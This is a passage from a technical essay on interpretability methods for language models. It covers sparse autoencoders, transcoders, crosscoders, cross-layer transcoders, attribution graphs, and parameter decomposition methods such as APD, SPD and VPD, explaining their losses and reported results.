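Examining the neurons in the compressed copy of *Sparse Transformer* one at a time could not have revealed the original's clear neurons. The case for learned features rests on the possibility that ordinary networks also have features that cannot be found this way. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and only a few features are active on any input, a wider and sparser set of units could give each feature its own unit.

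The earlier example of three features in two dimensions, with arrows at 120 degrees, shows why sparsity helps. When the first two features were active at strength 1, interference cut both readings to one half. Another approach is to find nonnegative strengths for which the scaled arrows add up to the vector in the layer. The three arrows sum to zero, so the solutions are $(1+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$ for any $t \ge 0$. The sparsest solution, $t = 0$, gives the correct strengths. Choosing the sparsest solution works whenever at least one of the three features is absent. This requires knowing the arrows, which nobody does for a real network, so a practical method has to learn them from a large number of activations.

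Four related methods try to do this. Each has an encoder, which turns activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder, which turns the list back into activations. The entries are called latents, a more cautious word than "features" because a latent may not match anything the network uses.

| Method | Reads | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Activations at one point in the network | The same activations |
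| Transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | The output of that MLP layer |
| Crosscoder | Activations of several layers | The same activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

### From activations to computation

An SAE divides the activations at one point in the network. For an activation vector $x$, the original design computes

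$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

A latent's encoder direction is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and its decoder direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The first term of the loss penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises the sum of the latents' activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

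This encoder is fast, but it is weaker than a search for the sparsest answer. In the three-arrow example, no encoder direction and bias will make a latent output 1 whenever the first feature is active at strength 1 and 0 whenever it is absent. The penalty causes another error, which Shi and colleagues call shrinkage. If a latent with a decoder of length one should have the value $f$, the loss $(f - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = f - \lambda/2$, so the latent's value is too low. Gated SAEs avoid this by computing separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and TopK designs don't need the penalty.

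SAEs describe what a layer represents but not how the network computes it. Suppose one SAE describes the input of an MLP layer and another describes what comes out. To connect a latent $z$ in the first to a latent $z'$ in the second, one has to go through the layer's neurons, whose activations form a vector $y$. The usual gradient-based attribution is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z},$$

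and the last factor changes with the input because every neuron is nonlinear. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that it activates some latent after the MLP. It doesn't show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the Polish latent always has this effect.

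Their answer is the transcoder, which has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the decoder's output. Since the transcoder takes the place of the whole layer, nobody has to trace anything through the neurons. If latent $i$ in an early layer has decoder $d_i$ and latent $j$ in a later layer has encoder $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

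$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. If $z_i$ is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the early latent adds 0.6 to the later one's input. The same calculation works for tokens. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens that contribute most are fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so we can identify it as a surname latent without running the model on any text.

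Transcoder latents don't seem to be less interpretable as a result. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which model each came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* offers a test with a known answer, because the output of its MLP layers is a sum of a few vectors. A transcoder had 3.8 times less error than an SAE on this test, and its decoder directions were 53 percent closer to the true vectors in cosine similarity. The test favours the transcoder, however, because the researchers had built exactly the kind of layer that the method assumes.

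### Latents that span several layers

Separate dictionaries for each layer find the same feature again and again if it stays in the residual stream. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe a hypothetical case in which two features persist and later layers combine them into a third. SAEs on every layer would need 13 latents for this, with arrows between them that mostly mean "still there". A crosscoder would ideally need three. It computes a single list of latents $f$ from the activations $a^l$ of all the layers, and then reconstructs each layer from that list:

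$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

The loss is

$$\sum_l \|a^l - \hat{a}^l\|^2 + \sum_l \sum_i f_i\, \|W^l_{\text{dec},i}\|.$$

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder vectors, so a crosscoder can't reduce the penalty by making activations small and decoders long. Each latent has one activation but a separate decoder vector for each layer. In the earlier "Texas" example, a crosscoder trained on the layers' outputs could represent Texas with a single latent whose decoder vectors are the two layers' contributions.

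Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with a separate SAE for each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. The crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss at large budgets, but it described the whole model with far fewer active latents. Most of its latents were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers around it, and their decoder directions drifted across layers. This is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but the same pattern would appear if one layer computed a feature and the next layers only amplified it.

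A crosscoder of this kind is no use as a substitute for the network's computation, because its encoder reads every layer at once. A latent could depend on layer 15 and help to reconstruct layer 3. The cross-layer transcoder fixes this by giving each latent one layer to read from. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the latents at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and the CLT predicts each MLP output $y^\ell$ from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

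$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The loss has the usual two parts:

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big).$$

In the second part, $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated. The tanh function levels off, so a very strong activation is penalised little more than a moderate one, and the penalty is closer to a count of active latents. With $L$ layers, a CLT has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, had 30 million latents. On average, 235 were active on a token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

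### Building an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP layer's output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues ran one for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence. With their largest CLT, which had 10 million latents, the two models agreed on the most likely next token half the time. Errors build up because small errors in early layers change the input to later ones.

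To study a particular prompt they therefore use a local replacement model, which they build as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the attention weights and normalisation factors, as in RelP, and also the output of each MLP layer.
2. Compute the CLT's latents from the original activations and subtract the CLT's reconstruction from each MLP output. The difference is an error node, a vector for one layer and one token position.
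3. Put the latents in place of the neurons, hold attention and normalisation at their recorded values, and add the error nodes as constants.

This model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly because it is constructed to do so, so the match doesn't show whether the latents follow the original mechanism. With everything else frozen, each latent's own threshold is the only nonlinear step left. Direct interactions between latents are therefore linear, and each is a simple product.

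An attribution graph records these interactions. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from its decoders to the target's encoder. Suppose a latent in layer 3 has activation 2, and its decoders for layers 3 and 4 have dot products of 0.2 and 0.1 with the encoder of a latent in layer 5. The edge through the residual stream is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Paths through attention heads add further terms, each multiplied by a frozen attention weight. The edges into a latent sum to its value before the threshold.

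Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that the inputs of each node sum to 1, and put them into a matrix $A$. Influence along paths of every length is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

They keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which usually removes nine nodes in ten, and then prune the remaining edges in a similar way.

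### Two graphs from input to output

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. The graph begins with latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three latents fire on "Digital", each for different contexts or capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters here, and all three feed the same later latents, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them by hand into one group. Attention heads carry information from the three words to the final token, where other latents promote D as the first letter, A as the second and G as the third. From layer 13 on, latents that promote "DA" plus another letter and latents that promote "DAG" itself raise the score of the right token. The word groups also affect the output directly. Latents for being inside an acronym and for an N at its start help to explain why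 the model continues the acronym instead of restarting it. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affects where attention goes.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group's activations in the original model. Suppressing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" latents, as the graph predicts. But with attention frozen, direct effects, such as a word's effect on its letter, are almost certain to appear, because the experiment changes the model's activations along a latent's decoder direction and the next latent reads them along a fixed direction. Only indirect effects further down the chain really test the graph, and the researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. A test that swaps one concept for another is harder to pass by accident. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey,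 Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The graph for 36 + 59 in the same model contains two largely separate routes. In one, latents for final digits activate a "6 + 9" latent, which promotes sums that end in 5. The other estimates the sum at about 92, and the two together give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, which is wrong only in the final digit.

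Latents such as "6 + 9" work as entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for them. Before the threshold, a latent's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A latent that fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No latent can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, so an intermediate step is needed.

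It is less clear whether the model itself uses a lookup table. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated and extended the method, point to evidence that transformers place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs don't recover this structure. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they may split a smooth curve into many separate latents. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it does addition in general.

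### How much the graphs explain

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. If the output gets 90 percent of its input from latents, and those latents get 80 percent of theirs from tokens, with error nodes supplying the rest, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. In this example, it would lie between 0.8 and 0.9.

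On a representative prompt for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for dictionaries of 10 million latents:

| Substitute for the MLP layers | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Each step is about equally complete with either method, so most of the CLT's advantage probably comes from needing fewer steps. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. As a rough check, keeping 80 percent at each of 2.3 steps leaves 60 percent, and keeping 78 percent at each of 3.7 steps leaves 40 percent. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they are an improvement only if the original model also takes that few steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that CLTs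 can turn deep chains into sums of shallow ones.

CLTs also did better in replications. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that they generally beat per-layer transcoders with about as many parameters, though not dramatically. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

Neurons did considerably worse than either kind of transcoder on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability in tests by Ameisen and colleagues. However, their baseline only set weakly active neurons to zero, without the trained linear maps that Shabalin and Piotrowski later added. Shabalin and Piotrowski also point out that the replacement score measures how well latents reconstruct activations, not how well the replacement model works by itself. One can improve while the other gets worse. When Lindsey, Ameisen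 and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to preserve the model's predictions, the KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

A more practical measure is how often people learn anything from a graph, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues put at about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

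### Unexplained computation

One reason for the failures is that error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that the user had disguised with scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. This is a problem for using the method on unusual prompts, which a dictionary is least likely to have learned to reconstruct.

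Defenders of the method can reply that error nodes at least show where an explanation ends, and that larger dictionaries shrink them. Better training also shrinks them, but slowly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 360 active latents per token. When each layer got ten of these, more than 40 percent of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, compared with 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers. They then let all the layers compete for the 360. Most middle layers got 12 to 14 and the last layer fewer than one on average, but the unexplained share across the whole model fell only from 27.6 to 27.1 percent.

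Graphs can also omit part of an explanation without an error node to mark the gap, because they include only active latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents. If the model wrongly answers a question about a half-familiar name, the cause may be that these latents were inactive. The graph would then leave them out unless researchers thought to add them.

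### Why attention goes where it does

Freezing attention leaves a different part of the computation unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word.

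Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. An attention head scores each earlier token by combining the residual stream at the current position, $x_q$, with the one at the earlier position, $x_k$. If SAEs split these vectors into latents with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and decoder directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

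$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \,\big(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

The largest terms show which combinations of latents attracted the head's attention. In the Sally example, some heads first copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks the name as an aunt's. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from what these heads read at "Sally", the model predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

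The method has also revealed unexpected mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, others do so when they clash, and each kind passes on a different signal. The model doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with yellow. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

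Understanding a circuit also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. With 16 heads per layer, two latents five layers apart have at least 17⁵, or 1.4 million, possible routes between them, because each layer offers 16 heads and the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only latents in neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through only one layer of heads. But without transcoders, attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold for only one prompt, the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The method also explains a head's score for each token, but doesn't automatically explain why one token received more attention than the others. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it showed that "correct answer" latents drew attention to 1945, but error nodes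 hid much of how the model identified the correct answer.

### Steps that the layer never took

The most serious objection is that a wider substitute may compute things that the original layer does not. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example, in which the layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using one ReLU for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these units. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with the first three values at 1 and the rest at 0. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activates on this input and produces the whole output for it. Using one active latent instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty, so training favours memorising the input, although the original layer does nothing special with it.

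One reply is that a transcoder has few ways to compute a layer's output differently from the model, because it must reproduce the model's actual state after each layer using only one nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. This argument is weaker for a CLT, whose latents can write to later layers without going through the steps in between. Another reply is to change how the transcoder is trained. In the original layer, a small change to one input affects only the matching output, but with the memorising latent, a change to any of the three inputs affects all three outputs. So the Jacobian, the matrix of these effects, differs between the two. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorising latent disappeared.

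That was a toy model. In a real network, superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian, so he doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable. Ameisen and colleagues tested a CLT for a real language model by making the same changes to the 18-layer model and to its local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test.

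## The case for pieces of the weights

A transcoder is a different network from the original layer, usually a wider one, so it can compute steps that the layer never took. Dividing the weights themselves rules this out, because they do the computing that produces the activations. If a set of pieces adds up to the original weights, switching some of them off changes only the numbers in the network's matrices, not its layers, neurons or nonlinear functions.

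The neurons of an MLP layer already divide its weights into pieces, since each neuron has its own row of the first matrix and its own column of the second. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and that its parts are polysemantic. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for other vectors, which they call parameter components, that add up to it. A component can involve many neurons, several attention heads or several layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that a single direction in the space of all weights would still hold this fact. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output when the network uses the fact,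 while removing the component would have no effect on other inputs.

Splitting the weights into components also gives a new definition of a feature, as a property of the input that activates a particular component. This avoids the slight circularity of defining features as the properties that a larger network would have a dedicated neuron for. It also explains why "cat plus car" is a poor feature, since a component for both would need the machinery to detect each of them and would be active more often than a component for either one. But the definition depends on how good the components are, and the approach assumes that a network leaves much of its machinery unused on any one input.

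### Four demands

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make four demands of parameter components:

- Together, they add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any set of components that includes the needed ones is enough to compute the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the demand for simplicity, one could call the whole network a single component. The demand about sets requires that the output stay the same when any subset of the supposedly unneeded components is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose one component raises a word's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unneeded components at once would count neither as needed. Removing just one changes the logit by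 3, so under the demand about sets both count as needed.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows what a good answer looks like. The matrix that turns the features' strengths into the layer's vector has the three arrows as its columns, and it splits into three pieces:

$$W = w_1 e_1^\top + w_2 e_2^\top + w_3 e_3^\top.$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of three numbers with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Each piece has rank one, so it reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. If only the first feature is active, the other two pieces read zero, so removing all or part of them does not change the output.

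The matrix that produces the three readings splits in the same way, but its unneeded pieces do affect the readings. When only the first feature is active, the other two pieces each give a reading of −½, which the ReLU turns into zero. The ReLU also turns any fraction of −½ into zero, so removing only part of either piece is harmless too. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, could not find these three pieces because it gives at most as many as the matrix's rank, which is two.

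### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts from random components and trains them as follows:

1. Run the original network on an input, and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up the $k$ components with the largest contributions, and run the network again with only this sum as its weights.
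3. Adjust the components so that the second run gives the same output as the first, while all the components together still add up to the original weights.

Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $P_c$ the components and $\kappa(x)$ the sum of those chosen for input $x$. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \text{MSE}\Big(\theta,\ \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_\theta(x),\ f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),$$

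$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{chosen}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. Each $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is a singular value of component $c$'s matrix in layer $l$. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, so when $p$ is between 0 and 1, the last loss favours components that have low rank and span few layers.

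Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they believed they knew the correct components. One was Elhage and colleagues' toy model with five features in two dimensions, where each column of the weight matrix should be a component. The components APD found matched the columns in direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 percent too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, they were about 6 percent too short. SAEs show similar shrinkage. Braun and colleagues suspect that APD's shrinkage comes from a conflict between the simplicity and minimality losses.

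A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two layers. APD found components for individual functions, and these components used neurons in both layers. An SAE or transcoder confined to one layer could not have found such components. But the result was less clean than for a one-layer version of the network, and more components covered two functions.

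APD is impractical for networks much larger than toy models. Every component is as big as the whole network, so in the worst case memory grows with the square of the number of weights. Researchers also have to choose $k$ in advance, though for a real network they would not know how many components an input needs. Even in toy models, APD often needed extensive tuning to find the right components. Its gradient estimates are also unreliable, because removing a whole component is a large change.

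### Random ablation of rank-one pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a new method, SPD. Instead of components as large as the network, it trains rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_c u_c^l\, (v_c^l)^\top.$$

Subcomponent $c$ of matrix $l$ reads the direction $v_c^l$ and writes the direction $u_c^l$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, these two directions take 3,840 numbers to specify, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Researchers can then group subcomponents from different matrices into full parameter components.

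SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed $k$ with a learned prediction. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts its causal importance $g$ on the current input, a number from 0 to 1 that says how far one can remove the subcomponent without changing the output. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. With an importance of 0.3 its mask can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and with an importance of 0 it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Writing $W'(r)$ for the masked matrices and $N$ for the number of weights, the losses are

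$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac1N \sum_l \Big\| W^l - \sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top \Big\|^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} = D\big(f(x \mid W'(r)),\ f(x \mid W)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l|^p.$$

A fourth loss is the same as the stochastic loss but masks only one matrix at a time, which makes training less noisy. The importance loss pushes every $g$ towards zero, and the stochastic loss pushes $g$ back up wherever the network needs the subcomponent.

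The random masks prevent a kind of cheating. Suppose a matrix copies two numbers unchanged and its inputs always point along one of the three arrows $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Any correct division into rank-one pieces has two pieces, and most inputs need both. But one could use three pieces, $w_1 w_1^\top$, $w_2 w_2^\top$ and $w_3 w_3^\top$, and keep only the one that matches the input. The piece $w_1 w_1^\top$ turns $w_1$ into $w_1$, so the output is right with only one piece active. The three pieces add up to 1.5 times the original matrix, but extra pieces that never count as needed can cancel the excess.

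This false division looks better than the true one as long as the unneeded pieces are all off together. Random masks can show that it is false because they leave some of those pieces on. If the input is $w_1$ and $w_2 w_2^\top$ is also at full strength, that piece adds $-\tfrac12 w_2$, and the output is about (1.25, −0.43) instead of (1, 0).

Bushnaq and colleagues tested nearly this case by inserting a copying matrix into the middle of the toy model with five features in two dimensions. SPD found the five expected subcomponents in the first weight matrix and only two in the copying matrix, although it had 20 available for each. It also succeeded with 40 features in ten dimensions. APD failed on this model. SPD caused almost no shrinkage, and its subcomponents were within about 3 percent of the right length in all the toy models of superposition. Lowering causal importance does not shrink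 the weights, because causal importance sets only the lowest value a mask can take.

SPD also worked on a three-layer network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons in total, while APD had struggled with more than two layers. These results still depended on the random seed. The two methods divided part of a simpler one-layer network differently. APD had split its output matrix into 100 components, whereas SPD treated it as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's answer is correct and APD's error came from a poor choice of $k$. APD's result had looked like a success at the time, which shows that a plausible division of a toy network can be wrong.

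Local loss landscape decomposition, a variant by Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), also looks for low-rank components of the weights but does not remove them. It computes how the difference between the network's output and a baseline output responds to small changes in the weights. It then looks for components such that, on each input, a few of them combined in the right proportions reproduce this response. This avoids testing combinations of ablations, but it relies on gradients, as APD does.

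### Ablations chosen to do damage

Random masks test the average case, and with thousands of subcomponents they are very unlikely to include the few combinations that do the most damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models with random masks alone, a deliberate search found masks that removed only supposedly unneeded subcomponents yet made the output worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds such a search to training.

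VPD first makes the sum of the pieces exact by adding a remainder for each matrix:

$$W^l = \sum_c u_c^l\, (v_c^l)^\top + \Delta^l.$$

The remainder always has a causal importance of zero, so the network has to work whether it is present or not. A separate loss keeps it small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \frac1N \sum_l \|\Delta^l\|^2.$$

The stochastic loss stays, with random masks on a random selection of the matrices. The new adversarial loss uses the same formula but chooses $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible:

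$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_r\ D\big(f(x \mid W'(r)),\ f(x \mid W)\big).$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly. During training, an optimiser takes three steps towards it on each batch of text and carries its progress over to the next batch. This makes the decomposition more robust, but a longer search still finds damaging combinations.

The other new loss addresses simplicity. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the direction they read and one when it pointed the opposite way. The neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski split by sign had the same problem. Merging two jobs into one rank-one piece does not increase the importance loss if the network never needs both jobs at once. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. Let $n_c$ be the sum of $g_c^p$ over all the token positions in a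 batch, and let $BT$ be the number of positions. With the sums running over all matrices, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{BT} \sum_c n_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{BT} \sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c).$$

Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs, each with an importance of 1 at four positions. Then $n_c$ is 8, and the subcomponent's term in the frequency loss is 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4. Using a separate subcomponent for each job reduces the total to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6, without changing the importance loss, so the frequency loss favours the split.

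The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

The importance and frequency weights need careful tuning. If they are too high, the decomposition stops reproducing the network, and if they are too low, it keeps too many subcomponents active.

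### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a broad collection of text. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, which contain more than half of the parameters. They allotted 38,912 subcomponents to the other 24 matrices. At the end, 9,972 of these were still alive, meaning that their mean causal importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above zero at a given token position, about 2 percent of those alive.

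Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, so their ranks can total at most 18,432. If the ranks are close to that limit, fewer than 10,000 rank-one pieces are too few to add up to the weights. A large part of the matrices must then lie in dead subcomponents and remainders, which the decomposition treats as irrelevant to ordinary text.

The model's performance with only the needed pieces depends on the masks. The table gives its loss when predicting the next token, where lower is better. The last column shows how much of its original training computation the full model had used when it reached the same loss.

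| Subcomponents kept (without remainders) | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the pieces that count as needed, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94. Because loss improves very slowly late in training, the model then predicts no better than it did about an eighth of the way through. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one similar figure for another method, which is 10 percent for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. VPD reached about the same level while replacing every layer, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

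Many of the pieces have recognisable functions. For example, after an opening angle bracket and "u,v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP subcomponent in layer 2 lowered this to 0.243, and removing one in layer 3 instead lowered it to 0.158. Removing both lowered it to 0.046, and other closing symbols became more likely. The model still detected that something was open, but these two subcomponents seem to carry much of the information about which kind of bracket it was.

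### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers at once and measured how much worse its predictions became. How to count active parts fairly isn't obvious because, for example, a CLT latent can write to several layers, while VPD needs subcomponents from two matrices for each MLP. They therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and active parameters. VPD had the lowest loss at a given level of sparsity on all three measures.

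This advantage came at least partly from the training objective. VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce the output of each MLP layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. The transcoders also trained on fewer tokens, 500 million compared with the roughly 13 billion implied by VPD's published batch size and number of steps, although VPD had to decompose the attention layers too.

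VPD still had a narrower advantage over transcoders trained on the final output, which overfitted to the setting they were trained in, while VPD did not. During training, each transcoder may receive the original model's activations, receive activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders, or be the only substitute in the model. If a substitute computed what its layer computes, the setting would matter little.

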